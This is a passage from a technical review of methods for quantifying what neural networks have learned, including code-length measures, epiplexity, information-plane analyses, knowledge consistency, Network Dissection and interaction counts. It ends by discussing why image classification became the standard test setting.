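| Next 250 | 1.32 | 0.32 | 250 |
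| Last 500 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 250 |

Encoding the labels takes 1,420 bits from the untrained start and 320 from the trained start, so information transfer is 1,100 bits. If the untrained network catches up, further labels add nothing to the saving. With a larger $k$, the measure therefore reflects fast learning as well as good initial predictions. Comparisons are fair only when $k$ is the same. Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 for MNIST, its variants and CIFAR-10, and 10,000 for the other datasets. They report most results in thousands of nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

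They also repeated the random-label test on CIFAR-10. Information transfer stayed close to zero no matter how many training examples the network had memorised. With real labels, after a short initial phase, information transfer grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training examples and then levelled off.

### Tests on text, characters and photographs

The most direct test used artificial text with a known amount of content. Zhang and colleagues generated the text with simple models in which each word depends only on the one before it, and they varied the number of independently sampled word pairs. They then trained LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time. Information transfer rose almost linearly with the known content, with a correlation of about 0.98. The measure can therefore track how much there is to learn, at least for regularities much simpler than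 those of natural language, but the test doesn't show that the absolute number of bits is right.

On images of single characters, a network that classified ten Japanese characters had clearly more information than one that classified ten digits. A network that classified English letters into 47 classes had even more, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the task. Some of that difference may come from the number of classes, since encoding a label by guessing takes 5.55 bits with 47 classes and 3.32 with ten. This doesn't affect the comparison between digits and Japanese characters, which both have ten classes.

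Zhang and colleagues then used a network trained on MNIST as the starting point $\theta_0$, so that only new information counted. Digits with swapped labels (every 3 labeled as a 7, for example) added very little. Japanese characters and English letters added much less than they had from an untrained start, perhaps because they share pen strokes with digits. For pictures of clothes, the drop was smaller. The same trained network can therefore score high or low depending on the reference model.

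CIFAR-10 has four classes of vehicles and six of animals, which allowed a test of whether the amounts add up. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on one part of the task and then on all ten classes (the figures are in thousands of nats):

| First task | Gained from the first task | Gained from then learning all ten classes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling vehicles apart | 1.07 | 2.23 | 3.30 |
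| Telling animals apart | 2.18 | 1.13 | 3.31 |
| Telling vehicles from animals | 0.82 | 2.46 | 3.28 |

Learning all ten classes directly gave 3.53. The three sums are nearly equal, and each is 6% to 7% lower. A real quantity of information should not depend on the order of learning, so the agreement is encouraging.

The overlap between vehicles and animals is less consistent. Learning vehicles first reduced the gain from animals from 2.18 to 1.45, a difference of 0.73. Learning animals first reduced the gain from vehicles from 1.07 to 0.54, a difference of 0.53. These differences should be equal, since shared information should be the same in both directions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the knowledge used to classify animals also serves for vehicles. That matches the difference of 0.53, but a difference of 0.73 would make it a third.

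### Comparing pretrained networks

To compare two pretrained networks, Zhang and colleagues subtract one network's information transfer from the other's and call the result the information advantage. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10, with AlexNet as the reference:

| Network and earlier training | Accuracy with no examples | After 100 | After 10,000 | Advantage (thousand nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
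| ResNet-18, recoloured CIFAR-10 | 70.8% | 71.9% | 84.6% | 1.33 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 10.0% | 58.9% | 91.8% | 2.44 |
| ResNeXt-50, ImageNet | 10.0% | 62.5% | 93.1% | 3.07 |
| ResNet-18, both datasets | 86.6% | 87.9% | 93.3% | 4.05 |

The ResNet-18 trained on recoloured CIFAR-10 images can already do the task, while the one trained on ImageNet predicts at chance until it has learned the ten labels. The recoloured-CIFAR-10 network would almost certainly score higher at $k = 1$, but the ImageNet network scores higher at $k = 5{,}000$ because it soon learns more from new examples.

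The choice of $k$ may also matter for language models on MultiNLI. XLNet-large had a higher information advantage than the RoBERTa-large trained only on unlabelled text (2.30 against 1.90). It was more accurate after 1,000 examples (76.9% against 69.2%) but less accurate after 50,000 (84.7% against 86.0%), so a much larger $k$ could reduce or reverse its lead in information advantage.

### Forgetting after several tasks

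Networks that learn several tasks in sequence often do badly on the earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Zhang and colleagues divided Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, into four tasks of 50 classes each. After a network had learned all four in turn, its accuracy on the first was 7.1%, compared with 56.6% for a network trained on that task alone. Its information about the first task had fallen much less, to 8.4 thousand nats, compared with 13.2 thousand. Across the four tasks, it had 73% as much information as a network trained on all of them together.

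Another experiment supports this result. When the researchers retrained only the final layer, which holds less than 2% of the weights, accuracy on the first task rose from 7.1% to 53.8%. The network had evidently kept most of the useful features and mainly lost the correct connection between features and labels.

The output layer alone can have a large effect on accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation, a method that discourages changes to weights that earlier tasks depend on. With a separate output layer for each task, average accuracy was 44.5%. With one output layer for all classes, it was 11.4%, and the network got nothing right on the first three tasks. The information was nearly the same in both cases, at 38.6 and 37.6 thousand nats.

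A similar pattern appeared in LSTMs that learned to predict the next word in news sentences about politics, the economy, medicine and film. Ordinary training on one topic after another preserved about 76% of the information in a network trained on all four together. A method that averages the weights from successive topics predicted words in the old topics far worse than ordinary training did, with a perplexity of 666 against 300 (perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between). But it preserved almost as much information, and after further training on a broader set of sentences the two had perplexities of 258 and 256.

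These figures may overstate how much the networks remembered, because the last three image tasks could also have taught them shapes and textures that are useful for the first. Zhang and colleagues do not report a comparison with a network trained only on the last three tasks, which would be needed to separate retained knowledge from relearned knowledge.

### What the method needs

Information transfer requires a normalised probability for the target, meaning that the probabilities of all possible targets add up to 1. Otherwise, a network could appear to save bits by giving every target a high score. The method doesn't need an image, a background or a class label for each input, as the LSTM tests show. Their target was running text, and its code length was the sum of the code lengths of its words. But each word came from a fixed vocabulary, so the tests don't cover real numbers or sets of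 boxes, which first need a suitable probability model.

The usual calculation assumes classes in one step, when it encodes the first block of labels. Blier and Ollivier, and later Zhang and colleagues, encode this block with a uniform code over $K$ classes, so a task without classes needs a different default code for it.

The method also needs new examples with known targets and a lot of computing time. Zhang and colleagues made each block 1.5 times as large as the one before. If the first block has 100 labels, ten blocks are enough for 10,000 labels, which requires nine rounds of training from the untrained start and nine from the trained one. The training procedure has to be the same throughout a comparison because, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* explains, a higher learning rate (larger changes to the weights at each step) can lower the final loss and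 still make the code longer.

The same paper shows that rare knowledge adds little to an average over examples. A rule that saves 1 bit on 5% of the inputs adds only 0.05 bits to the average saving per example, even if those inputs matter most to a user.

### Epiplexity and the structure in data

Information transfer measures knowledge about a chosen task. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask instead how much structure a learner with limited computing power can find in a dataset, whatever the later task may be. For data $X$ and a limit $T$ on running time, they look for the program $P^*$ that gives the shortest total description:

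$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\right\}$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the expected code length of the data under the program's probabilities. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data. The remaining code length is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this learner. Fair coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as any longer one. There is also a conditional version for predicting labels from inputs.

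One way Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity is by measuring the area under a network's loss curve above its final loss. They credit this method to Zhang and colleagues, who described it mainly to point out that it counts memorised noise. This matters less when the network sees each example only once, and Finzi and colleagues warn that overfitting could distort the result. They add that the result is not guaranteed to be an upper limit on the program's length, and that the program is not guaranteed to run in the allowed time.

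Their more rigorous alternative is requential coding, which *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. A student network generates a list of possible training examples, and a teacher network chooses among them so that the chosen examples follow the teacher's probabilities. Alice sends only the position of each choice in the list. Bob has the same student and random seed, so he can generate the list himself without the teacher.

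The number of bits needed is approximately the Kullback–Leibler divergence from student to teacher, which measures how far their probabilities differ. If both give heads a probability of 0.5, the divergence is zero, whereas sending the result of an actual toss always takes 1 bit. If the teacher gives heads a probability of 0.9 and the student still gives it 0.5, the divergence is about 0.53 bits. Each batch of examples also adds a small number of bits. The code length therefore depends on what the student still has to learn, not on the number of weights or the randomness of the data. Qiu and colleagues put the computation at about 2.33 times that of ordinary training, while Finzi and colleagues found the method 2 to 10 times slower than the prequential estimate in practice. The prequential estimates were usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly ranked datasets similarly.

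Finzi and colleagues found that, for the same computing budget, web text had the most epiplexity, chess games had less and small photographs had the least. More than 99% of the information in the photographs was random to the networks, mostly unpredictable detail in the pixels. These results are for models that generate whole images, so they don't mean that classifying photographs requires little knowledge.

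Finzi and colleagues also trained networks on chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. Predicting the final position from the moves is fairly easy. The reverse is harder, and it gave a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. Networks trained on the harder order were about as good at chess puzzles as the others and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. But Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good results on a particular task, because the measure doesn't distinguish relevant from irrelevant structure.

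Later work has used the idea as a training objective. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) analyses an approximation by Zhang and Levin that gradient descent can optimise directly.

More structure in a model is not always better, either. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change step by step according to a simple rule. As the computing budget grew, the networks at first learned a growing number of approximate rules for the patterns, and the estimated epiplexity rose. Beyond a certain budget, a network that worked through the intermediate steps did better, probably because it had learned the simple rule. The estimated epiplexity then suddenly fell. A network that had learned the exact rule would score higher on information transfer, because its predictions save more bits.

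## Estimating mutual information, comparing features and counting concepts

Code length depends only on a network's predictions, so it can't show where in the network the knowledge is or what it is about. Other methods analyze a layer's features, the effect of different parts of the input on the output, or the weights.

### The information plane

According to information bottleneck theory, a good layer keeps all the information in the input that helps to predict the target and discards the rest. Researchers have tested this by repeatedly estimating, during training, the mutual information $I(X;L)$ between the input $X$ and the layer's feature $L$, and the mutual information $I(Y;L)$ between the target $Y$ and $L$. A chart with these two quantities as its axes is called the information plane, and each layer follows a path across it as training proceeds.

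Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby popularised these charts in 2017. In their charts of a small network, $I(Y;L)$ rose quickly at first, and $I(X;L)$ then fell slowly. They linked this second phase, known as compression, to good performance on new examples. If they were right, a chart could show why a network had learned well. Geiger (2020) reviewed their work along with 19 other studies in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*.

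$I(X;L)$ is uninformative for an ordinary network. Such a network is deterministic, so the same input $X$ always gives the same feature $L$. Knowing $X$ leaves no uncertainty about $L$, so $I(X;L)$ equals the entropy of $L$. If the input is continuous, the feature usually is too, and specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many digits. The mutual information is then infinite both before and after training.

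Researchers can avoid an infinite value of $I(X;L)$ by treating the dataset as the complete list of possible inputs. But a network almost always produces a different feature for each image, so each feature identifies its image. With 512 images, $I(X;L)$ is then $\log_2 512$, or 9 bits, however much the network has learned.

The published charts show changing values because they plot estimates. A common estimator divides the range of each feature value into bins and counts the examples in each bin. Geiger illustrates the effect of the bin width with 512 examples from four equally common classes, whose features form one cluster per class:

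| Width of the bins | Estimate of $I(X;L)$ | Estimate of $I(Y;L)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every example has its own bin | about 9 bits | 2 bits |
| Each class fills several bins | about 4 bits | 2 bits |
| Each class fills one bin | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Most examples share one bin | about 0 bits | about 0 bits |

Shrinking the features has the same effect as widening the bins, which is a problem when comparing networks. The rescaling of weights that left Ma and colleagues' entropies unchanged could lower an estimate that uses fixed bins.

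The activation function, which a layer applies to each of its values, matters for a similar reason. Tanh keeps values between −1 and 1, and training pushes many of them towards the two ends, where they share bins. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, has no upper limit, so its values can spread over more bins during training. Several studies found compression with tanh and none with ReLU. Other estimators add noise to the features instead of sorting them into bins, but their results depend on the amount of noise.

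Of the 20 studies in Geiger's review, six observed compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. Only nine took a position on whether compression causes good performance on new examples. Two supported the idea, six rejected it and one did both. Geiger concludes that the apparent compression usually fits a geometric explanation, in which the features shrink or form clusters.

Convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, provide some of the best evidence against the original claim. Estimates of $I(X;L)$ for these layers often stay close to the maximum throughout training, yet the networks perform very well. Nguyen and Choi avoided estimation by studying a small network whose neurons switch on or off at random, which allowed them to calculate both quantities exactly. Both rose during training, with no compression phase. Geiger still considers the charts useful for studying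 the geometry of features, and for networks in which $I(X;L)$ is finite.

The other axis, $I(Y;L)$, is easier to interpret because a classifier has a limited number of possible targets. With ten equally common classes, it cannot exceed 3.32 bits. Estimates can still be far off. One study put it at about 1 bit for the last layer of a digit classifier with 96.93% accuracy, but Fano's inequality, which relates errors to missing information, implies that the true value is at least about 3 bits.

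Unlike a class label, a target that can be any real number sets no upper limit on mutual information, so a binning estimator must also divide the target into bins. Geiger's review doesn't cover networks trained for regression. Information-bottleneck training for numeric targets needs its own assumptions about how those targets are distributed.

### Knowledge consistency

Another approach is to check whether two networks have learned the same thing. *Knowledge Consistency between Neural Networks and Beyond* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2019) defines the knowledge in a layer as the set of visual concepts that its features encode. It assumes that the concepts two networks share are usually reliable.

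Comparing the features value by value would not work. If a network shuffles the values in one layer and the next layer reverses the shuffle, the features look different but the knowledge is the same. Liang and colleagues therefore take the features $x$ and $x^*$ that two trained networks produce for the same images, and train a small additional network $g$ to predict $x^*$ from $x$. This splits $x^*$ into several parts:

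$$x^* = x^{(0)} + x^{(1)} + \dots + x^{(K)} + x^{\Delta}$$

A linear transformation of $x$ is enough to produce $x^{(0)}$, while $x^{(k)}$ requires $k$ non-linear steps. The remainder, $x^{\Delta}$, is the part that $g$ cannot reconstruct. Training minimises

$$\lVert g(x) - x^* \rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p^{(k)}\right)^2$$

where $p^{(k)}$ controls the size of the more complex parts. The penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, encourages $g$ to use the simplest transformation that works.

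Suppose the first network's feature consists of two values, $a$ and $b$. A value in the second network equal to $a + 2b$ belongs to $x^{(0)}$. A value equal to the larger of $a - b$ and 0 needs one non-linear step. A value that depends on the color of a bird's beak, which the first network does not encode, belongs to $x^{\Delta}$.

Liang and colleagues tested the method only on image classifiers, using photographs of birds, dogs and everyday objects, each cropped to its subject. In one experiment on birds, they compared an AlexNet with 56.97% accuracy to a ResNet-34 with 73.09%. They used the term "unreliable" for the parts of AlexNet's feature that ResNet-34 could not reconstruct. A new classifier trained on AlexNet's full feature reached 60.3% accuracy, and one trained without the unreliable parts reached 65.6%.

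They also looked for AlexNet's "blind spots", the parts of ResNet-34's feature that AlexNet could not reconstruct. Adding these to the reconstructed part raised accuracy by 16.1%. This is weak evidence for the method, because the two parts add up to ResNet-34's own feature by definition. The gain nearly equals the original gap of 16.12 percentage points between the two networks.

The improvement from 60.3% to 65.6% has a similar weakness. The cleaned feature is calculated from ResNet-34's feature, so some of the gain may come from ResNet-34 being the stronger network. A fairer test avoided this problem by pairing networks with the same design and different starting weights, and it found smaller gains. Two ResNet-18s scored 34.74% and 35.00%, and a classifier using only the part they shared reached up to 38.45%. Two ResNet-50s scored 29.98% and 31.15%, and the shared part reached up to 31.84%.

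Liang and colleagues measure how much two networks disagree by dividing the variance of $x^{\Delta}$ by the variance of the whole feature. For networks that differed in their starting weights, this ratio was 0.086 in a middle layer of AlexNet and 0.776 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-34. They attribute the high value to overfitting. But when they trained two ResNet-34s on different halves of the data, the ratio was only 0.275. Less training data should make overfitting worse, so their explanation seems incomplete.

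The decomposition uses no class labels and could also be applied to networks that predict numbers or boxes. However, it needs a second network, and it measures agreement between the two rather than the amount of knowledge in either. If two networks trained on the same photographs both learned to recognise ducks by the water around them, this shared mistake would count as consistent knowledge. An untrained network would also be perfectly consistent with an exact copy of itself.

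One experiment comes closer to measuring an amount of knowledge. It compared a network trained to distinguish 320 species of birds and dogs with one trained only to separate birds from dogs. The first network's features could reconstruct more of the second's than the reverse. This is consistent with the first network having learned more, but the method only compares two particular networks.

### Network Dissection

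Knowledge consistency does not name the concepts that two networks share. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to match individual units of a network to concepts such as "head" or "tree". The units are usually convolutional filters, each of which scans an image for one pattern and produces a map of its responses.

The method requires images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe the steps. Researchers keep the places where a filter's response is above a threshold, enlarge the resulting map to the size of the image, and compare it with the marked pixels. If $M(x)$ is the area that the filter highlights in image $x$ and $L_C(x)$ is the area marked as concept $C$, the score is

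$$\text{IoU}(C) = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L_C(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L_C(x)|}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose a filter highlights 100 pixels in one image, the bird's head covers 120, and 80 pixels are in both areas. In a second image, the filter highlights 60 pixels, the head covers 80, and the overlap is 20. The intersections add up to 100 pixels and the unions to 260, which gives an IoU of about 0.38. If this is above a chosen threshold, the filter counts as a detector for heads. Counting the different concepts with at least one detector then gives a number for the whole layer.

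Segmentation networks learn from the same kind of marked areas, but here the areas are used only for measurement. Researchers have used them mostly to inspect classification networks, which never saw them during training. Bau and colleagues later applied the approach to networks that generate images. When they removed the units that matched "tree", the generated scenes contained fewer trees. The score therefore doesn't depend on a class label, but it does need features with a spatial layout, so it can be used on object detectors but not on sentences, which have no pixels to mark.

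The main objection is that the method can count only the concepts on its list. Lee and colleagues point out that accurate explanations require a comprehensive list with labelled images, which is difficult to obtain. If a filter responds to wet feathers and nobody has labelled them, the method finds either no match or a less accurate one. A longer list can also raise the count without any change in the network.

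CLIP-Dissect, a later method, replaces the masks with CLIP, a model that measures how well images and texts match. It uses CLIP to compare the images that a filter responds to most strongly with 20,000 common English words. Another method, MILAN, generates a description instead of choosing from a list. Both methods reduce the need for annotation, but the count still depends on the available words and on what the additional model can recognise.

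A single filter may also not be the right thing to count. Fong and Vedaldi found that combinations of filters represent concepts better than individual filters do, so a count of single filters can miss a concept that is spread over several. Mu and colleagues found that a filter often matches a combination of concepts, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", better than it matches any single concept. Part of that improvement is expected, because searching more descriptions can only raise the best score.

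Even a good match doesn't show that the network uses the concept. Lee and colleagues describe the same problem for probes, which can detect a property in the features even if the network doesn't use it to make predictions. Researchers can instead look for a direction in the layer's features that separates images with stripes from images without them. They can then move the features of zebra photographs in that direction and check how often the probability of "zebra" rises. This is better evidence that the network uses stripes, but checking the probability requires a class.

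### Interaction counts

Interaction counts, such as those of Cheng and colleagues, measure how the input affects the output, so they don't need a list of concepts. They come mainly from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which also developed knowledge points and knowledge consistency. The method needs a trained network, an input divided into $n$ units, and a single number $v$ that summarizes the output. To hide a unit, researchers replace it with a baseline value, such as a neutral color for an image patch.

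For a set of units $S$, the interaction effect is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_T)$$

where $x_T$ is the input with only the units in $T$ visible. The formula extends the earlier calculation for a dog's eye and nose to sets of any size. Game theorists know it as the Harsanyi dividend. The effects of all the sets, including the empty one, add up to the score for the complete input.

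For classifiers, $v$ is usually the log-odds of the correct class, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero when the probability $p$ is one half. Suppose a network judges whether the phrase "not too bad" is positive and gives these scores:

| Visible words | Score $v$ | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| not | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| too | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| bad | −2 | −2 |
| not, too | −1 | 0 |
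| not, bad | 0.5 | 3 |
| too, bad | −3 | −0.5 |
| not, too, bad | 1 | 1.5 |

The effect of "not" and "bad" together is $0.5 - (-0.5) - (-2) + 0 = 3$, which suggests that the network has learned how negation works. For all three words, the effect is $1 - (-1 + 0.5 - 3) + (-0.5 - 0.5 - 2) - 0 = 1.5$. The effects add up to 1, the score for the full phrase.

Researchers then count the interactions whose absolute value reaches a threshold. In this example, a threshold of 1 gives three interactions and a threshold of 0.5 gives six.

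*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) distinguishes these AND interactions, which require all the units, from OR interactions, which require only one. For example, either of two spotted patches on an animal may be enough for the network to detect a speckled pattern. The output has to be split into an AND part and an OR part, and many splits are possible. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) describes a method that learns the sparsest split, in which the fewest interactions have a clear effect.

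A few interactions account for most of a network's behaviour. An input with ten units has 1,024 possible sets, and *HarsanyiNet* (2023) reports that most of the possible interactions in its experiments had effects close to zero. According to *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023), a small number of interactions can approximate the output for every masked version of an input, so they compactly describe the network's response to that input. But the low counts depend partly on the method, because researchers may choose the sparsest split and remove small amounts of noise from the output before counting.

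It is less clear that an interaction is a concept. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) acknowledges that no theory guarantees a definition of concepts that fits human cognition well. The group defends its definition on mathematical grounds. The interactions reproduce the network's output, and *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) offers a proof that the Harsanyi dividend is the only faithful measure of these effects. The dividend also satisfies seven axioms, including one that requires the effects to add up to the output.

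This is a good reason to trust interactions as a description of the function the network computes. It does not show that they are knowledge, because the formula works for any function, including one computed by an untrained network or by a network that has memorised random labels. As with knowledge points, a count of interactions needs to be compared with the count from a network that has learned nothing.

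The effects of large sets are also harder to estimate accurately, because the effect of a set with $m$ units combines $2^m$ scores. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of $\epsilon$, the error in the effect has a standard deviation of $2^{m/2}\epsilon$. For ten units, that is 32 times the standard deviation for a single score. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* notes that small amounts of noise can significantly change the interactions, especially those among many units.

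The choice of $v$ is the step that assumes a classifier. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) uses the log-odds of the correct class as one possible setting, but the formula accepts any number. A predicted house price could therefore serve as $v$ directly, though the threshold would then be an amount of money. An interaction worth 1,000 euros has a value of 1,000 if the network predicts prices in euros and 1 if it predicts them in thousands of euros, so the threshold would have to change with the unit.

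For a language model, $v$ could be the log-odds of one next word. The count would then describe a single prediction rather than all the knowledge the model encodes about the text. The exact calculation also becomes impractical for longer inputs, because if every word is a unit, a sentence of 30 words has more than a billion possible sets of words.

### Statistics of weights and neurons

Some researchers look for signs of learning in the weights and neurons without first identifying concepts. *Deep Neural Networks as Complex Networks* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2022) treats neurons as points in a graph and weights as the links between them. One of its statistics, node strength, is the sum of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights plus its bias, a constant that the neuron adds to its input. Neuron strength also depends on the values that arrive through the incoming links. Layer fluctuation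 measures how much node strength varies within a layer.

None of these statistics uses a class label. La Malfa and colleagues trained groups of 30 networks, some to classify images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and others to reconstruct them. The distributions of the statistics differed between the two datasets, but the networks also differed in size and in the variance of their starting weights, which was 0.5 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10. The differences in the statistics may therefore have little to do with what the networks learned.

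Their own analysis of untrained networks shows how much these choices matter. If the starting weights are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the strength of a neuron with $K$ links has variance $K\sigma^2$. Before any training, with $\sigma^2 = 0.05$, the variance of the strength is 10 for a neuron with 200 links and 100 for one with 2,000.

La Malfa and colleagues also claim that the statistics distinguish networks that perform well from those that perform badly. They compared three CIFAR-10 classifiers with accuracies of 38%, 49% and 54%, which had about 28,000, 450,000 and 7 million weights respectively. But accuracy rose with size, and the statistics followed similar trends in all three. A convincing test would compare networks of the same size.

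They cite Scabini and Bruno (2021), who found a high correlation between other graph statistics and classification performance. Such a correlation could help predict accuracy without test data, but it would not make the statistics a measure of knowledge, because accuracy does not measure knowledge either.

In *DeepKnowledge*, Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas (2024) focus on neurons that seem to remain useful when the data changes. They run a trained image classifier on a familiar dataset and an unfamiliar one, such as handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. For each image, they record which neuron has the highest activation (output value). This gives each neuron a distribution over the images for which it is the most active.

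They then compare a neuron's two distributions using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Their preferred setting selects neurons with a distance between 0.01 and 0.05 that also respond most strongly to more images in the unfamiliar dataset than in the familiar one. They call these transfer knowledge neurons.

As a check, Missaoui and colleagues retrained the classifiers with additional images that strongly activated these neurons. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points in four of five cases and by 6.8 points in the fifth. Sometimes the chosen images were barely better than random ones. For LeNet-5, a small image network, accuracy on MNIST rose from 98.10% to 99.04% with the chosen images and to 98.89% with random ones. The neurons may help find useful training images, but these results are limited evidence that the neurons hold the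 network's general knowledge.

The final score in DeepKnowledge measures how thoroughly a test set exercises selected neurons, not how much the network knows. Missaoui and colleagues group each selected neuron's activations into clusters and calculate the share of all possible combinations of clusters that the test set triggers. This coverage score depends heavily on how many neurons are included. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it fell from 82.69% with 14 neurons to 0.62% with 73. It also changes with the test images, even when the network stays the same. For LeNet-4 on MNIST, it rose from 37.39% to 51.11% when the researchers added images altered to mislead the network.

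## Why image classification became the usual test

Researchers tested most of the methods described so far on image classification, often alongside other tasks. The table lists tasks from each method's own paper.

| Method | Source | Tasks tested include |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of discarded information, images | Ma and colleagues | Image classification, image reconstruction |
| Entropy of discarded information, text | Guan and colleagues | Writing a letter sequence backwards |
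| Visual concepts | *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* | Image classification |
| Knowledge points | Zhang and colleagues | Classification of images and 3D point clouds, sentence sentiment, question answering |
| Prequential code length | Blier and Ollivier | Image classification |
| Information transfer | Zhang and colleagues | Image classification, sentence pairs, next-word prediction |
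| Code length of probes | Voita and Titov | Part of speech of each word |
| Epiplexity | Finzi and colleagues | Modelling of text, chess games and whole photographs |
| Knowledge consistency | Liang and colleagues | Image classification |
| Network Dissection | Bau and colleagues | Image classification, later image generation |
| Interaction counts | Cheng and colleagues | Image classification |
| Graph statistics | La Malfa and colleagues | Image classification, image reconstruction |
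| DeepKnowledge | Missaoui and colleagues | Image classification |

Ten of the thirteen rows include image classification, and several of the papers also cover text or point clouds. But in most of the other experiments, the network's output was still a choice from a fixed list of words, letters or positions in a passage. The clearest exceptions are the two reconstruction tasks, where the output is a grid of numbers. No row includes a network that predicts a single quantity such as a price, draws boxes around objects, labels every pixel or translates sentences.

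The table is a convenience sample of methods from the previous sections, and a systematic search could give different proportions. Some of the papers also contain further experiments. Six of the rows come from work involving Quanshi Zhang's group, so part of the concentration on image classification may reflect one group's habits. Geiger's review of 20 information-plane studies can't correct for this because it dealt with classifiers from the start.

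### A choice made for simplicity

*Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* limits itself to object classification "to simplify the story". The paper's distinction between relevant and irrelevant visual concepts could apply to any task, but it equates relevant concepts with the foreground and irrelevant ones with the background only when it uses classification as its example. Its formulas depend on this step.

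The 2022 paper on knowledge points extended the experiments to text and point clouds but still covered only classification, and its title ends with "for Classification". Zhang and colleagues also simplified the training by first training the student's lower layers only to imitate the teacher's features, and then training the layers above on the class labels. If the features and labels had both been used to train the same layers, it would have been hard to tell which had produced a given knowledge point. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, trained their distilled networks on the classification loss plus half the distillation loss.

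A classifier makes this separation easy because a single path leads from the feature to the label. A detector usually learns the positions and classes of its boxes with separate losses, so the same experiment would require more decisions. Starting with classifiers was reasonable for a paper meant to explain why distillation works, but it is a weaker basis for a general measure of knowledge.

### Detection data without detection

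In both papers on distillation, the networks trained on ILSVRC-2013 DET and Pascal VOC 2012 were classifiers, although the names of these datasets can suggest a wider range of tasks. Researchers built ILSVRC-2013 DET to test object detection, and Pascal VOC 2012 also provides boxes around its objects. The distillation researchers used the boxes to cut out single objects, and the networks only classified them.

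For Pascal VOC, the researchers made each crop 1.2 times the width and height of the object's box to get stable results. For ILSVRC, they used a factor of 1.5. They also cropped the bird photographs using their boxes, for both training and testing.

In a photograph of 500 by 400 pixels, a dog might fill a box of 100 by 80. Enlarging each side of the box by a factor of 1.5 gives a crop of 150 by 120 pixels, which is 9% of the photograph. The network receives none of the other 91%, including any other animals there. A detector would have had to search the whole photograph, determine how many objects it contained and place a box around each, but a person had already done this for the classifier by drawing the box.

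The ILSVRC crops had a wide margin because the box also marked the foreground, so a crop that followed it exactly would have left no background to use as a baseline. With a factor of 1.5, the box covers about 44% of the crop, or roughly 114 of the 256 grid cells. A network equally likely to have knowledge points anywhere in the crop would therefore have a foreground ratio $\lambda$ of about 0.44.

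The trained networks were far above this level. On the first fully connected layer of AlexNet, *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* reports a $\lambda$ of 0.99 for the student and 0.98 for the baseline on the ILSVRC crops, which left the ratio almost no room to show a benefit from distillation. On the Pascal VOC crops, the VGG-19 student had many more foreground points than its baseline on the same layer (46.38 against 28.65) but a slightly lower $\lambda$ (0.77 against 0.78). Both results concern how a network uses an object that someone else has located, so they are not evidence of how much a network knows about locating objects.

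The ten-category test on MSCOCO, another collection with annotated objects, was also a classification task.

### What made classification convenient

The papers document some of the practical causes, one of which is their research question. The 2020 paper presents its work as part of a line of attempts to explain distillation, including the idea that a student benefits from "soft targets", the teacher's probabilities for all the classes. The metrics were tools for testing hypotheses about this kind of training, so they were developed in the same setting, classification.

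The computation required also limited the experiments. Zhang and colleagues used only the land mammals from ILSVRC because training on the entire dataset would have been too computationally demanding. Measuring knowledge points adds to the computation because the noise sizes have to be optimised separately for every image and layer. The learning-speed metrics require repeating this for networks from different epochs. With 100 images, 50 epochs, two layers and two networks, that would make 20,000 optimisations. It is plausible that the extra computation needed to train detectors discouraged researchers from using them, although they don't state this in the papers.

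The need for a foreground is documented as well, and photographs with one annotated object each required less improvisation than point clouds or text.

Zhang and colleagues checked $\lambda$ against a separate measure, classification accuracy, and found that the two rose together during training. They do not say that they chose classification because it allowed this check, but a single, familiar score makes the comparison easy. The usual scores for detection depend on both the class and the position of each box, so a change in the score could have more than one cause.

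Other causes are inferred from how the methods work. A classifier produces one answer per image, so researchers do not have to choose which of several outputs a metric should explain. This especially helps with interaction counts, which require a single number to summarise the output. The object also tends to be near the middle of the image, especially after cropping, which makes it easier to separate from its surroundings.

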